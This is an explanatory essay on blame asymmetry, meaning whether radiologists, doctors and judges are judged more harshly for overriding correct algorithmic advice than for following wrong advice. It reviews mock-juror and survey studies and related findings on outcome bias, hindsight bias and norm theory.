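# Blame for Overriding an Algorithm That Turns Out to Be Right

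## What is being compared when an override goes wrong

Doctors, judges and military staffs now make many decisions with a decision aid, which is software that gives a person a prediction, score or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. A person follows the aid by deciding as it recommended, whether from agreement or deference, and overrides it by deciding against the recommendation after seeing it. Either choice can end in harm, and a patient, jury, employer or electorate may then judge the person who made it. Blame asymmetry means judging a person more harshly for overriding correct advice than for following wrong advice when the harm is the same. It matters even before anything goes wrong, because a doctor who expects more trouble from wrongly overriding the aid than from wrongly following it has a reason to go along with software she doubts.

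### One injury, two stories

A patient arrives at hospital with signs of a stroke. Most strokes are caused by a clot, but some are caused by bleeding, which t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, makes worse. So the doctors order a CT scan of the brain, and a radiologist reads it alongside software that detects bleeding. The software flags a bleed, but the radiologist sees nothing she would call blood and reports the scan as clear. The patient gets t-PA, the bleeding worsens, and the injury is irreversible. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes how researchers put this case, in outline, to mock jurors (study participants who decide a hypothetical case as a juror would).

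In a second version of the case, the patient, the scan and the faint bleed are the same, but the software marks the scan as clear. The radiologist again sees no blood and reports none. The patient gets t-PA and suffers the same injury.

She read the scan the same way in both stories, and only the software's output differed. When it gave an alert, she overrode correct advice, and when it gave the all-clear, she followed wrong advice.

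| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows** | No harm: she reports a real bleed, or clears a clean scan | Harm: she accepts a false all-clear and misses a bleed, or accepts a false alarm and the patient goes without a drug he needs |
| **She overrides** | Harm: she dismisses a true alert, or reports a bleed on a scan the software had correctly cleared | No harm: she finds a bleed the software missed, or dismisses a false alarm |

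On a yes-or-no question, the radiologist's final answer is wrong if she follows wrong advice or overrides right advice, and correct in the other two cases. So among cases that ended in harm, the advice was wrong whenever she followed it and right whenever she overrode it. Nobody can hold the harm and the advice constant and vary only her choice, because the other choice would have spared the patient.

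This is usually true, but a patient can bleed after t-PA even when everyone read the scan correctly, and when there are more than two options, as with a drug dose, the software and the doctor can both be wrong in different ways. In the standard case, an observer who blames the overriding doctor more could be reacting to her departure from the recommendation or to her having received a correct warning. The observer might also split the blame between doctor and software when the software gave a false all-clear, butblame only the doctor when the software was right. Comparing the two stories alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

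One way around the problem is to keep the advice and the override the same and vary something else. Penn State describes an experiment in which 282 participants read a case where the software flagged a scan and the radiologist found no bleed. The versions differed only in whether she had also read the scan once before seeing the software's result. This design isolates the effect of how a person overrides the software, but not the effect of overriding itself.

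All four cells occur in practice. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a multicentre study, the software detected all 12 bleeds that radiologists missed, and the radiologists diagnosed all 45 that the software missed. The software also raised false alarms on 12.65% of scans without a bleed, against 0.17% for the radiologists. An alert that someone is considering dismissing can be far more likely to be false than real. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* covers emergency scans on which the software caught six of the 12 bleeds that trainee radiologists had missed but raised 101 false alarms, or about 17 for each bleed it added. Many false alarms are also easy to recognise, as the examples in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* illustrate. Dismissing alerts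 is therefore part of competent work with such software, and only a small share of overrides are mistaken.

Two tendencies in how people use decision aids can lead to the harmful cells. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, which leads people to accept false all-clears. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative, which leads them to dismiss true alerts. Both are patterns over many decisions, so a single missed bleed is not evidence of either. A radiologist who gives every alert the weight justified by its track record will still sometimes dismiss a true one.

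### Three comparisons that look like one

The blame asymmetry is the difference in blame between overriding an algorithm and following it. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that mock jurors considering the stroke case were less likely to find the radiologist liable when she agreed with the software than when she disagreed.

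A separate comparison is between overriding a correct AI alert and having no AI. The radiologist misses the same bleed in both cases, and the only difference is whether a correct alert was on the record. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, made this comparison when he told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

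Comparing people who followed the software with people who had no aid tests whether a wrong all-clear protects the person who accepted it from blame. It might, if observers think the software misled her or that its agreement shows the bleed was hard to see. It might also have no effect, or even count against her if observers suspect she let the machine do her job.

The comparisons fit together by subtraction. Call the blame for the missed bleed B:

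B(override) − B(follow) = [B(override) − B(no aid)] − [B(follow) − B(no aid)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 jurors in 100 would find against a radiologist who missed a bleed while working without software. If 60 would find against one who missed it after overriding the software, and 40 against one who missed it after following the software, the gap of 20 is entirely a penalty for overriding. If the numbers are 40 and 20, the gap is the same size but is entirely protection for following. A radiologist who cares only about blame for a missed bleed would rather not have the software in the first case, but in the second she would want it switched on and want to agree with it. An experiment needs a no-aid condition to distinguish the two cases.

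### Who blames, and with what

"Blame" also takes several forms, and different people impose them. The patient, the family, colleagues and the public can all blame the radiologist morally without any formal procedure, and she can feel regret or guilt herself. A judge or jury can hold her civilly liable and award damages if they find her negligent, meaning that she fell short of what a reasonably competent professional would have done. An employer, a licensing board or, for an officer, the chain of command can impose professional discipline. An elected judge can also lose votes over a defendant she released, and an officer can lose a promotion without being accused of anything.

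These forms can rise together. Prentice and Koehler (2003), in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave 211 students acting as mock jurors a malpractice case and asked separately whether the doctor was negligent, what damages he owed, whether he deserved substantial blame, whether he bore heavy moral responsibility and whether the state medical society should suspend his licence. The version that drew more findings of negligence also drew more blame, more moral responsibility and more support for suspension. But the same people gave all these answers on one questionnaire. Licensing boards and promotion panels have different information and interests, so evidence about jurors should be applied to them with some care.

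### Outcomes, hindsight and departures from the normal course

Psychologists have described several habits of judgement that could make a failed override look worse than it was, but they do not all relate to the asymmetry in the same way.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the 8% risk in both versions, so his death was not new evidence about the quality of the decision.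 The sample was tiny, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a bias in the same direction.

Baron and Hershey say that judging a decision by its outcome is not always a mistake. If the person judging knows less than the decision-maker did, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Outcome bias cannot by itself produce a difference in blame between the two stroke stories, because the patient's injury is the same in both. But outcome bias can explain why a radiologist hears about the one true alert she dismissed and never about the false ones.

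Hindsight bias affects judgments of probability. Once people know what happened, it seems to them to have been more likely all along. The classic demonstration is a 1975 paper, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Those who read an added sentence reporting a British victory put it at 57.2%, though the instructions asked them to judge in light of the passage. When people in a further experiment were asked to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have foreseen. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with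 890 participants, and two failed ones.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is hard to persuade lay jurors to excuse a specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it for themselves. That applies with or without software. A correct alert may make it harder still, because jurors can then point to a specific warning that the specialist rejected. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's remark that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". The jurors see the true alert without the 101 false alarms. This is a plausible reason for hindsight to count more heavily against someone who overrode an algorithm, but neither Fischhoff's experiments nor Berlin's remark tests it.

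Norm theory comes closest to predicting an asymmetry. Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue in *Norm Theory* that people make sense of an event afterwards by comparing it with alternatives that come easily to mind, and that it is easier to imagine undoing a departure from the normal course. They asked 92 people about two men who had similar accidents while driving home, Mr Adams on his regular route and Mr White on a route he took only for a change of scenery. Of those asked, 82% said Mr White would be more upset. By extension, if following the software is the normal course, people can easily imagine the user having followed it, and the failed override draws more blame.

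The last step, from upset to blame, is less certain. In another of Kahneman and Miller's cases, a hitchhiker robs two drivers, Mr Jones, who almost never gives lifts, and Mr Smith, who often does. Most people (88%) expected Mr Jones to feel more regret, but 77% expected others to criticise Mr Smith more. Kutscher and Feldman (2019), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, found the same pattern with 342 people. They also tried twice to reproduce an older finding that people award more compensation to a shooting victim when he was shot in a shop he rarely used. The awards did not differ, though the ratings of his regret did. People seem to regret breaking their own habits, but criticism from others may depend more on whether they did something most people don't do.

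The size of these effects also depends on how researchers ask. The meta-analysis *Impact of past behavior normality* found a very strong effect on regret in studies that presented the routine and exceptional cases side by side. Kutscher and Feldman found a weaker effect when each participant saw only one case, as a jury does.

The omission effect, which is closely related to norm theory, is the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than the same harm done by failing to act. Kahneman and Miller report that 92% of respondents expected more regret from an investor who lost out by switching shares than from one who lost the same sum by staying put. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) tested moral judgement with a story about a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the salad dressing. Participants rated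 him a little under half a standard deviation more immoral when he recommended the dressing than when he kept quiet and let the opponent order it. Unlike a radiologist, however, the tennis player wants to do harm.

Prentice and Koehler designed their malpractice case to separate the effect of switching treatments from the effect of using an unconventional one. A cancer patient died after her doctor either switched her treatment or left it alone, and the treatment she ended up on was either conventional or unconventional. In every version, three experts testified that the other treatment would have saved her. Switching made little difference, with 58% of jurors finding negligence when the doctor switched and 56% when he did not. Jurors found negligence more often after the unconventional treatment than after the conventional one, both when the doctor had switched (68% against 48%) and when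 he had not (62% against 50%). Prentice and Koehler call this a bias. A lawyer might answer that negligence is defined partly by what other competent doctors do, so some of the difference comes from jurors applying the legal standard.

How this result applies to overrides depends on what counts as normal. Overriding is a departure in a hospital that expects its radiologists to follow the software, but it is routine where they dismiss false alarms all day, and there norm theory gives no reason to single it out. The omission effect is also hard to apply, since dismissing an alert may involve doing nothing. The psychology therefore allows for an asymmetry, in which people are blamed more for overriding good advice than for following bad advice, but does not guarantee one. There are three competing views of it. The first is that the asymmetry is real and pushes people to comply with software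 against their own judgement. The second is that people who defer to bad advice get just as much blame, because others expect a professional to think for herself. The third is that the asymmetry exists and is justified, because someone who sets aside a correct warning deserves more blame than someone whom the software misled.

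## The view that overriding is riskier than following

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2019), law professor Harry Surden illustrates the pressure to follow software with the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant. A program has scored the defendant as high risk, but the judge thinks the score is wrong and releases him. He then commits another crime. Because the score is on the record, she has to explain why she set aside a warning that turned out to be right. If she had kept him in custody, she could have cited the score as her reason. Surden argues that adopting the recommendation is therefore the safer course for her.

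Surden does not welcome this. He cautions that a numerical score can look very precise even when a judge has little idea what it means in practice. He also worries that AI could change a legal system's values, such as independent judgement, without anyone intending it. In his example, the judge could come to defer without any law requiring it, just because she notices that following the score is easier to defend.

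The argument is that a score protects a judge who follows it, because she can pass some of the blame to the software, and exposes a judge who overrides it to more blame, because she has to account for rejecting correct information. Either claim alone would make overriding riskier than following, but experiments with a no-aid condition have produced conflicting results about which one is true.

The pressure on Surden's judge also depends on what the software recommends. If she detains a man who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out, whether she followed a high score or overrode a low one. So fear of blame gives her a reason to follow the software when it recommends detention, but much less reason to follow it when it recommends release.

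Surden offers reasoning but no data, and a survey experiment that tested a very similar case with members of the public did not find the gap he predicts. The evidence for his view comes mostly from medicine, where for 20 years researchers have been asking mock jurors about doctors and decision aids.

### Heeding and defying a decision aid

Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates stories in which a doctor's decision had turned out badly. In one version the doctor agreed with a computer aid. In others he followed the aid against his own opinion, overrode it, or had no aid. The students rated how much he was at fault.

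They blamed a doctor who had agreed with the aid or heeded it less than one who had no aid. They blamed a doctor who defied it about as much as one who had no aid. Overriding therefore carried more blame than following, but only because following reduced blame. Even a doctor who doubted the advice and gave in to it was blamed less, and this is the behaviour that worries people who hold this view.

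The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, but when Pezzo and Pezzo asked them how a layperson would judge the doctor, they predicted the undergraduates' answers accurately. The claim that blame pushes people to comply depends on such predictions, because blame can influence a doctor's decision only if she anticipates it.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, with 59 undergraduates, using an aid made a doctor's wrong diagnosis look less bad, but it also made a correct one look less impressive. The participants seemed to give the software some of the credit as well as some of the blame.

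Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, ran a study much closer to a trial. They sent a DVD of a malpractice case to a national sample of jury-eligible adults. The patient had possible appendicitis, with either many symptoms or few, and the doctor either operated or did not. In half the versions, the doctor had used a diagnostic aid.

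Jurors were more likely to side with the doctor if he operated on a patient with many symptoms or did not operate on one with few. Whether he had used an aid made no difference to the verdict. The aid mattered only among jurors who had found against him. They wanted to punish him more if he had overridden it than if he had followed it.

The aid added up the patient's symptoms, so a doctor who overrode it was also going against the symptoms. Jurors held that against him whether or not an aid was involved. If the study had not included versions without an aid, the result would have looked like a penalty for overriding.

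The verdict result is in some doubt because an earlier conference report on the DVD trial found the opposite. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006), in *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, had usable answers from 655 of the 1,000 people who received the DVD. The aid was the Alvarado score, a points total for suspected appendicitis. The patient scored either 4, which does not fit appendicitis, or 7, which makes it probable. Jurors were more likely to find that the doctor had fallen below the standard of care, the test of negligence, if he had used the score and ignored a high result.

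The journal article came later and should probably count for more, but I would not lean hard on either version of the verdict.

Both reports include the finding about punishment, but it is based on the 249 jurors who had found a breach. Because their own verdicts put them in this group, those who found a doctor in breach for overriding the aid may already have been harsher than those who did so for following it.

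### When the software recommends unusual treatment

Legal scholars had worried instead about doctors who follow an AI's advice. Malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who accepted advice to do something unusual might be taking the greater risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 on 2,000 adults chosen to represent the US population.

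Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely uses an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommends either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

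When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.77 and doctors who rejected it 3.87. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 4.55. Giving the standard dose therefore did not protect doctors who rejected the nonstandard advice, whom participants rated slightly lower than those who followed it.

The table arranges the same four numbers to compare doctors who gave the same dose and caused the same harm. It also gives the results of a replication, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), which put the case to new samples in 2023 and 2024.

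| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

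In the 2020 survey, overriding the AI lowered the doctor's score by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave. Giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. The two effects add together, so rejecting unusual advice did not help the doctor. She gained 0.68 points for giving standard care but lost 1.22 for overriding the AI.

Tobia and colleagues checked whether this average combined two groups, one that cares only about the AI and one that cares only about standard care. The ratings did not split into two clusters, and when asked directly, 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint of importance.

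The analysis left out many participants, however. Of the 2,060 who finished the survey, 693 failed questions that checked whether they had understood the story. Of those who remained, 761 had read about a doctor accepting the advice and 595 about one rejecting it. Uneven losses can distort an experiment, but the results held up when the researchers included everyone.

Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among 1,202 US adults, but the penalty for overriding was only 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. This runs against the original paper's prediction that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as the technology became more common. Two surveys three years apart cannot show why the effect shrank. Opinions about AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in some other way.

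The researchers chose Germany because judges there usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles a malpractice case, while US juries hear experts hired by each side. The study's 248 German physicians therefore represent the experts whose views would matter most in such a case. They were more lenient overall than the public, and their penalty for overriding was clear only when the doctor had given the nonstandard dose. Among 1,358 German adults, the penalty was clear only for the standard dose. The effect has the same direction throughout the table, but outside the United States it is small and clear only in some comparisons.

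Most of these ratings are also above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The average participant thought that a reasonable doctor could have overridden the AI, though less firmly than when the doctor had followed it. Rating how reasonable a decision was is different from finding a doctor negligent, and a drop of 0.42 points might change few verdicts.

Both studies also assume that harm has occurred. A doctor's risk of liability is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance that a jury finds against her if harm occurs. Suppose jurors are 50% more likely to find against a doctor who overrides the software than against one who follows it. Overriding would still lower her risk if it cut the chance of harm by more than a third. A doctor who is confident that the software is wrong may therefore be legally safer overriding it, even if jurors dislike overrides.

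Neither study included a doctor working without AI, so neither can separate protection from penalty.

### The missed bleed and the missed cancer

Michael Bernstein and colleagues made that comparison in a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. The study is the strongest evidence for the view so far. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, the participants were 1,334 English-speaking adults in the United States. Of these, 652 read the case of the missed brain bleed, and 682 read about a radiologist who missed a cancer in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. Participants in both groups said whether they sided with the plaintiff suing the radiologist.

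The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group read nothing about AI. Two groups read that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and two read that the AI had caught it. One group in each pair also learned how often the AI was wrong.

Among participants who were given no error rates for the AI, 72.9% sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case when the AI had caught the bleed, and 50.0% did when it had also missed it. In the cancer case, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. The gap appeared in two quite different cases, though it was smaller in the cancer case, where more people sided with the plaintiff whether or not the AI had caught the cancer.

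Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) adds that just over 56% sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case when the story did not mention AI. That share was roughly 17 points higher when the radiologist overrode a correct alert and roughly six points lower when the radiologist followed a false all-clear, which together make up the gap of about 23 points. With about 130 people in each group, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point difference is unlikely to be.

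Pezzo and Pezzo had found the reverse, that following the aid protected doctors from blame and overriding it did not increase it. The newer study is larger and used ordinary adults instead of students, so it deserves more weight. But the two studies also describe different technology. Readers in 2006 may have expected little from a computer aid and so seen nothing odd in a doctor who ignored one.

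Bernstein thinks people judge a radiologist more harshly for contradicting AI because they tend to see it as magic that gets everything right. A researcher quoted by AJMC (2026) likewise suggested that unrealistic expectations of AI could explain the harsher judgment. If they are right, the penalty comes from a mistaken belief about the software, and better information should reduce it. But jurors may instead be drawing a sound inference, because a correct alert is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen the bleed.

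The study measured how people judge two radiologists who missed the same bleed, which differs slightly from the choice either radiologist faced. A radiologist looking at an alert can dismiss it and risk missing a bleed, in which case 72.9% of jurors would side against her, or accept it and risk a false alarm, which might keep t-PA from a stroke patient who needs it. Nobody in the study judged a radiologist for accepting a false alarm. If jurors would be just as hard on her for that, the pressure to comply would be weaker than it appears from the figures.

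Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, told Penn State Health News that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. He said patients undergo extra tests and experience anxiety as a result.

### Telling jurors how often the software is wrong

Bernstein and colleagues gave some participants error rates of two kinds. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's positive findings that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its negative findings that are wrong. A juror can use the first to judge how reliable an alert was when the radiologist dismissed it, and the second to judge how far to trust an all-clear.

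The two rates can be very different for the same software. Suppose the software reads 1,000 emergency scans, 100 of which show a bleed. It catches 90 of the bleeds and raises false alarms on 12.65% of the other 900 scans, the rate in the multicentre study of emergency scans. It would then produce 90 true alerts and about 114 false ones, for a false discovery rate of 56%. It would also clear 796 scans, 10 of which have a bleed, for a false omission rate of 1.3%. A radiologist would usually be right to disbelieve an alert from this software and to believe an all-clear.

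Disclosing the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. In the version of the brain bleed case where the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff fell from half to a third once they knew the AI's false omission rate. Brown University quotes Bernstein as saying that people who know that AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

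That explanation fits the case of a radiologist who overrode an alert better than that of one who followed an all-clear. Participants who read that the AI had missed the bleed already knew that it made mistakes. If the rate they read was low, it may instead have helped because they learned from it that such misses are rare and that trusting the all-clear was sensible.

Disclosing error rates may not remove the incentive to comply with the algorithm. Disclosure can reduce blame for following as well as for overriding, so the gap between the two may remain. To close that gap in the brain bleed case, disclosure would have to lower the share siding against the radiologist who overrode the algorithm from 72.9% to about a third.

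### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues also ran the 282-person experiment, which varied only how the radiologist read the scan before overriding a correct alert. It appeared in Nature Health in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When she read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient.

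The first figure is very close to the 72.9% in the earlier study, which supports that result. The second is close to the 56% who sided with the patient when the story did not include AI. Comparing separate studies is risky, but reading the scan independently first seems to have removed most or all of the penalty.

Participants placed less blame on the radiologist who read the scan twice, even though she had two chances to see the bleed and knew the second time that the software had flagged it. Perhaps they blame a radiologist who overrides partly because they suspect she did not look carefully, and a second reading eases that suspicion. The researchers did not ask participants for their reasons.

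The experiment also changed two things at once. The radiologist who read twice put in more effort, and she formed an opinion before the software could influence it. A hospital would want to know which of these matters, because a second reading takes time while recording a first impression may take very little. To find out, researchers would need a third group in which the radiologist reads the scan twice but sees the AI's result before both readings.

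AJMC points out that nobody knows whether reading twice also lowers blame for following an AI that has missed the abnormality. If it does, following might still be less risky than overriding.

### From a questionnaire to a verdict

In both radiology studies, participants read a short written case and answered individually. A real jury discusses the case first, which could widen the gap. Suppose a jury of 12 reaches the verdict that most of its members favor at the start. If each juror has a 50% chance of siding with the patient, at least seven will do so in about 39% of juries. If each has a 72.9% chance, that rises to about 92% of juries. The 23-point gap between individuals would grow to more than 50 points between juries.

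Discussion among jurors could also narrow the gap, because any one of them could ask how often the software raises false alarms, and the disclosure results suggest that the answer would help the radiologist.

Expert witnesses would probably raise the question in any case. The radiologist's expert could explain why colleagues dismiss alerts every day, while the patient's expert could point to the bleed on the scan. Tobia and colleagues note that jurors would normally hear one expert in favour of taking the AI's advice and one against, and that nobody has tested whether jurors tend to believe the one who favours the AI. The published version of the DVD study, which came closest to showing people a trial, found no effect on the verdict, which is some reason for caution.

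Real cases are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, had received its first claims in which the use of AI was a possible factor.

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so there may be few verdicts even if claims increase. Tobia and colleagues observe that the two sides still negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. A lawyer who expects jurors to punish an override will advise the doctor to settle for more, and the doctor's colleagues may hear about the settlement without learning what a jury would have decided.

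## The view that people who defer are blamed just as much

Surden's judge can use the score as an excuse only if other people accept it. Suppose a program rates a defendant as low risk, the judge releases him, and he hurts someone. She can say that the program misled her, but the public gave the decision to her, not the program, and may expect her to have made it herself. On this second view, following the software doesn't protect her from blame, and critics could fault her both for the bad decision and for letting software make it.

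On this view, people may still severely blame a judge who dismissed a correct warning, as long as they are about as harsh on a judge who accepted a false reassurance. In the earlier notation, the view is that B(follow) is at least as high as B(no aid), and B(override) is no higher than B(follow).

If this view is right, fear of blame gives a judge no general reason to follow the software. She would be blamed equally for the same harm whether she followed the software or overrode it, so she can reduce the blame she expects only by making harm less likely. That means following the software when she thinks it is right and overriding it when she thinks it is wrong.

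### A drunk driver on probation

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked the American public about a case very like Surden's, which they learned of only after designing their own. A judge can sentence a man to prison or probation for repeat drunk driving. In every version she chooses probation, and he then causes another drunk-driving accident, which kills a pedestrian.

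In one of the seven versions, the judge decides without advice. In the other six, she gets advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice is either for probation, and she follows it, or for prison, and she overrides it. Participants rated her blame from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal).

The researchers pooled two samples chosen to match the US population. The first, from June 2021, was the 923 of 1,500 people who passed attention checks. The second was 1,842 people from a panel run by the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago.

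Participants blamed the judge who followed the algorithm roughly 0.8 points more on the ten-point rating than the judge who had no advice, and they blamed the judge who overrode it roughly 0.5 points more. These differences are about 9% and 6% of the full scale.

Ozer and colleagues preregistered the prediction that following the algorithm would lower blame and overriding it would raise it. Overriding did raise blame, though only weakly. But following the algorithm also raised blame, so there was no asymmetry.

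The difference between following and overriding was not statistically significant. About 395 people read each version, and a rough calculation from the published effect sizes gives a margin of error of about 4.5% of the scale. The measured gap was 3% in the opposite direction from what Surden would expect, so the study could have missed an override penalty of 1% or so, but probably not a large one.

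All these effects are small. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers, ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 across the versions with advice, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Ozer and colleagues doubt that effects of this size would change anyone's overall opinion of the judge, and they found no effect on whether participants would vote for her.

For an elected judge, the voting result may matter more than the blame ratings. But respondents were answering about a one-paragraph story, and a survey can't easily reproduce the effect of a rival who could spend a whole campaign reminding voters that the judge ignored a warning.

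Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a judge can pass blame to the software.

The source of the advice, whether the algorithm, the probation officer or both, also made no significant difference, so a general dislike of algorithms does not explain the results. Ozer and colleagues had suspected that the public might see an algorithm as one more expert adviser. They cite earlier research suggesting that people want experts to help officials more with carrying out decisions than with making them.

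Participants who identified more strongly with the Republican Party blamed the judge more both for following the algorithm and for overriding it, so the gap between the two stayed about the same. Participants who trusted algorithms more blamed her less for following, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, following an algorithm could start to protect people from some blame as the public comes to trust algorithms more.

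The researchers acknowledge two limits of the study. It covers only wrongful release, not needless imprisonment, which nobody can detect. The versions with advice were also worded differently from the version without it, and participants may have reacted to the wording. That is a reason to be careful with the 9% and the 6%, but it is less of a problem for comparing following with overriding, since those two versions were worded almost identically.

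Taken at face value, the figures would give judges a slight reason to avoid advice, since judges who had none were blamed least. They also suggest that lenient scores would not make it politically safe to send fewer people to prison. Ozer and colleagues say that algorithms will not be a shortcut to reducing mass incarceration in the United States.

### Blame for giving up one's own judgement

The researchers ran a second study in March 2022 to see whether the result would hold and find out why it happened. Of the 3,656 people who took part, 1,423 passed the attention check. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the judge had no advice, followed the algorithm or overrode it.

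This time neither following nor overriding had a statistically significant effect on average blame. The estimates were in the same direction as before but smaller. So we can't safely conclude that following an algorithm makes people blame a judge more, but following it did not reduce blame in either study.

Ozer and colleagues tested three possible explanations. The first was that people expect more accuracy from a judge who has an algorithm to help her. Participants who thought the judge should have got the decision right blamed her more, but giving her the algorithm's advice did not raise that expectation.

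The second was trust in experts, which the researchers measured by asking participants how much they distrusted seven kinds of expert. When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33% more than those with the least. When she followed it, they blamed her about 17% less, though the link between trust and blame was not statistically significant in that case. Only participants with the highest trust in experts, a minority of the sample, blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm more than one who had no advice.

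The average of roughly zero may therefore combine people who react much as Surden predicts with people who think a judge is entitled to ignore an expert and may even approve. That matters for decision-makers who answer to someone other than the general public. Members of a disciplinary panel, for instance, might trust expert advice more than most voters do, and so judge an override more harshly. The researchers did not test this.

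The third explanation was that people thought the judge abdicated her responsibility by following the algorithm. After reading the story, participants were asked whose evaluation the decision had reflected and whose it should have reflected. Those who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that she should have relied more on her own judgement, and people who said so blamed her more. In written comments, participants regularly stressed that the judge should use her own judgement, and one wrote of judges that "they hold the office".

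The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much this mattered. They estimated how much following the algorithm changed the belief that the judge should have relied on herself, then multiplied that by the effect of the belief on blame. The result was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 66% of the total effect of following the algorithm on blame.

The 66% is a share of an effect too small to distinguish from zero. If 0.017 is about two-thirds of the total effect, the total is about 0.026, or roughly a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale.

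Ozer and colleagues themselves question the result, noting that critics consider mediation analysis vulnerable to confounding, that this sample had some particular problems, and that the estimate did not look very robust. The researchers could assign the stories at random but not the beliefs, so someone angry about the pedestrian's death might blame the judge first and then conclude that she should have thought for herself.

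Abdication is therefore a plausible reason why following the algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that she wasn't protected.

### What patients think of a doctor who uses a computer

If relying on a machine is itself a fault, people should think less of a professional who does it, even when they are not looking for someone to blame. Researchers have tested this with patients.

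In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) asked students to imagine seeing a doctor about a possible ankle fracture or, in a second experiment, a possible blood clot in a deep vein. The doctor used no computer aid, an unspecified aid, or one developed at a prestigious medical centre. In a third experiment, they gave a similar scenario to 74 patients in a clinic waiting room. In all three experiments, participants thought the doctor who used no aid had the best diagnostic ability.

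A fourth experiment bears more directly on overriding. The researchers randomly assigned 131 third- and fourth-year medical students to read about a doctor who had no aid, followed an aid's recommendation, or overrode it by treating the patient either more or less aggressively than it advised. The students, who might soon use such aids themselves, again rated the unaided doctor highest, whether the aided doctor followed the recommendation or not.

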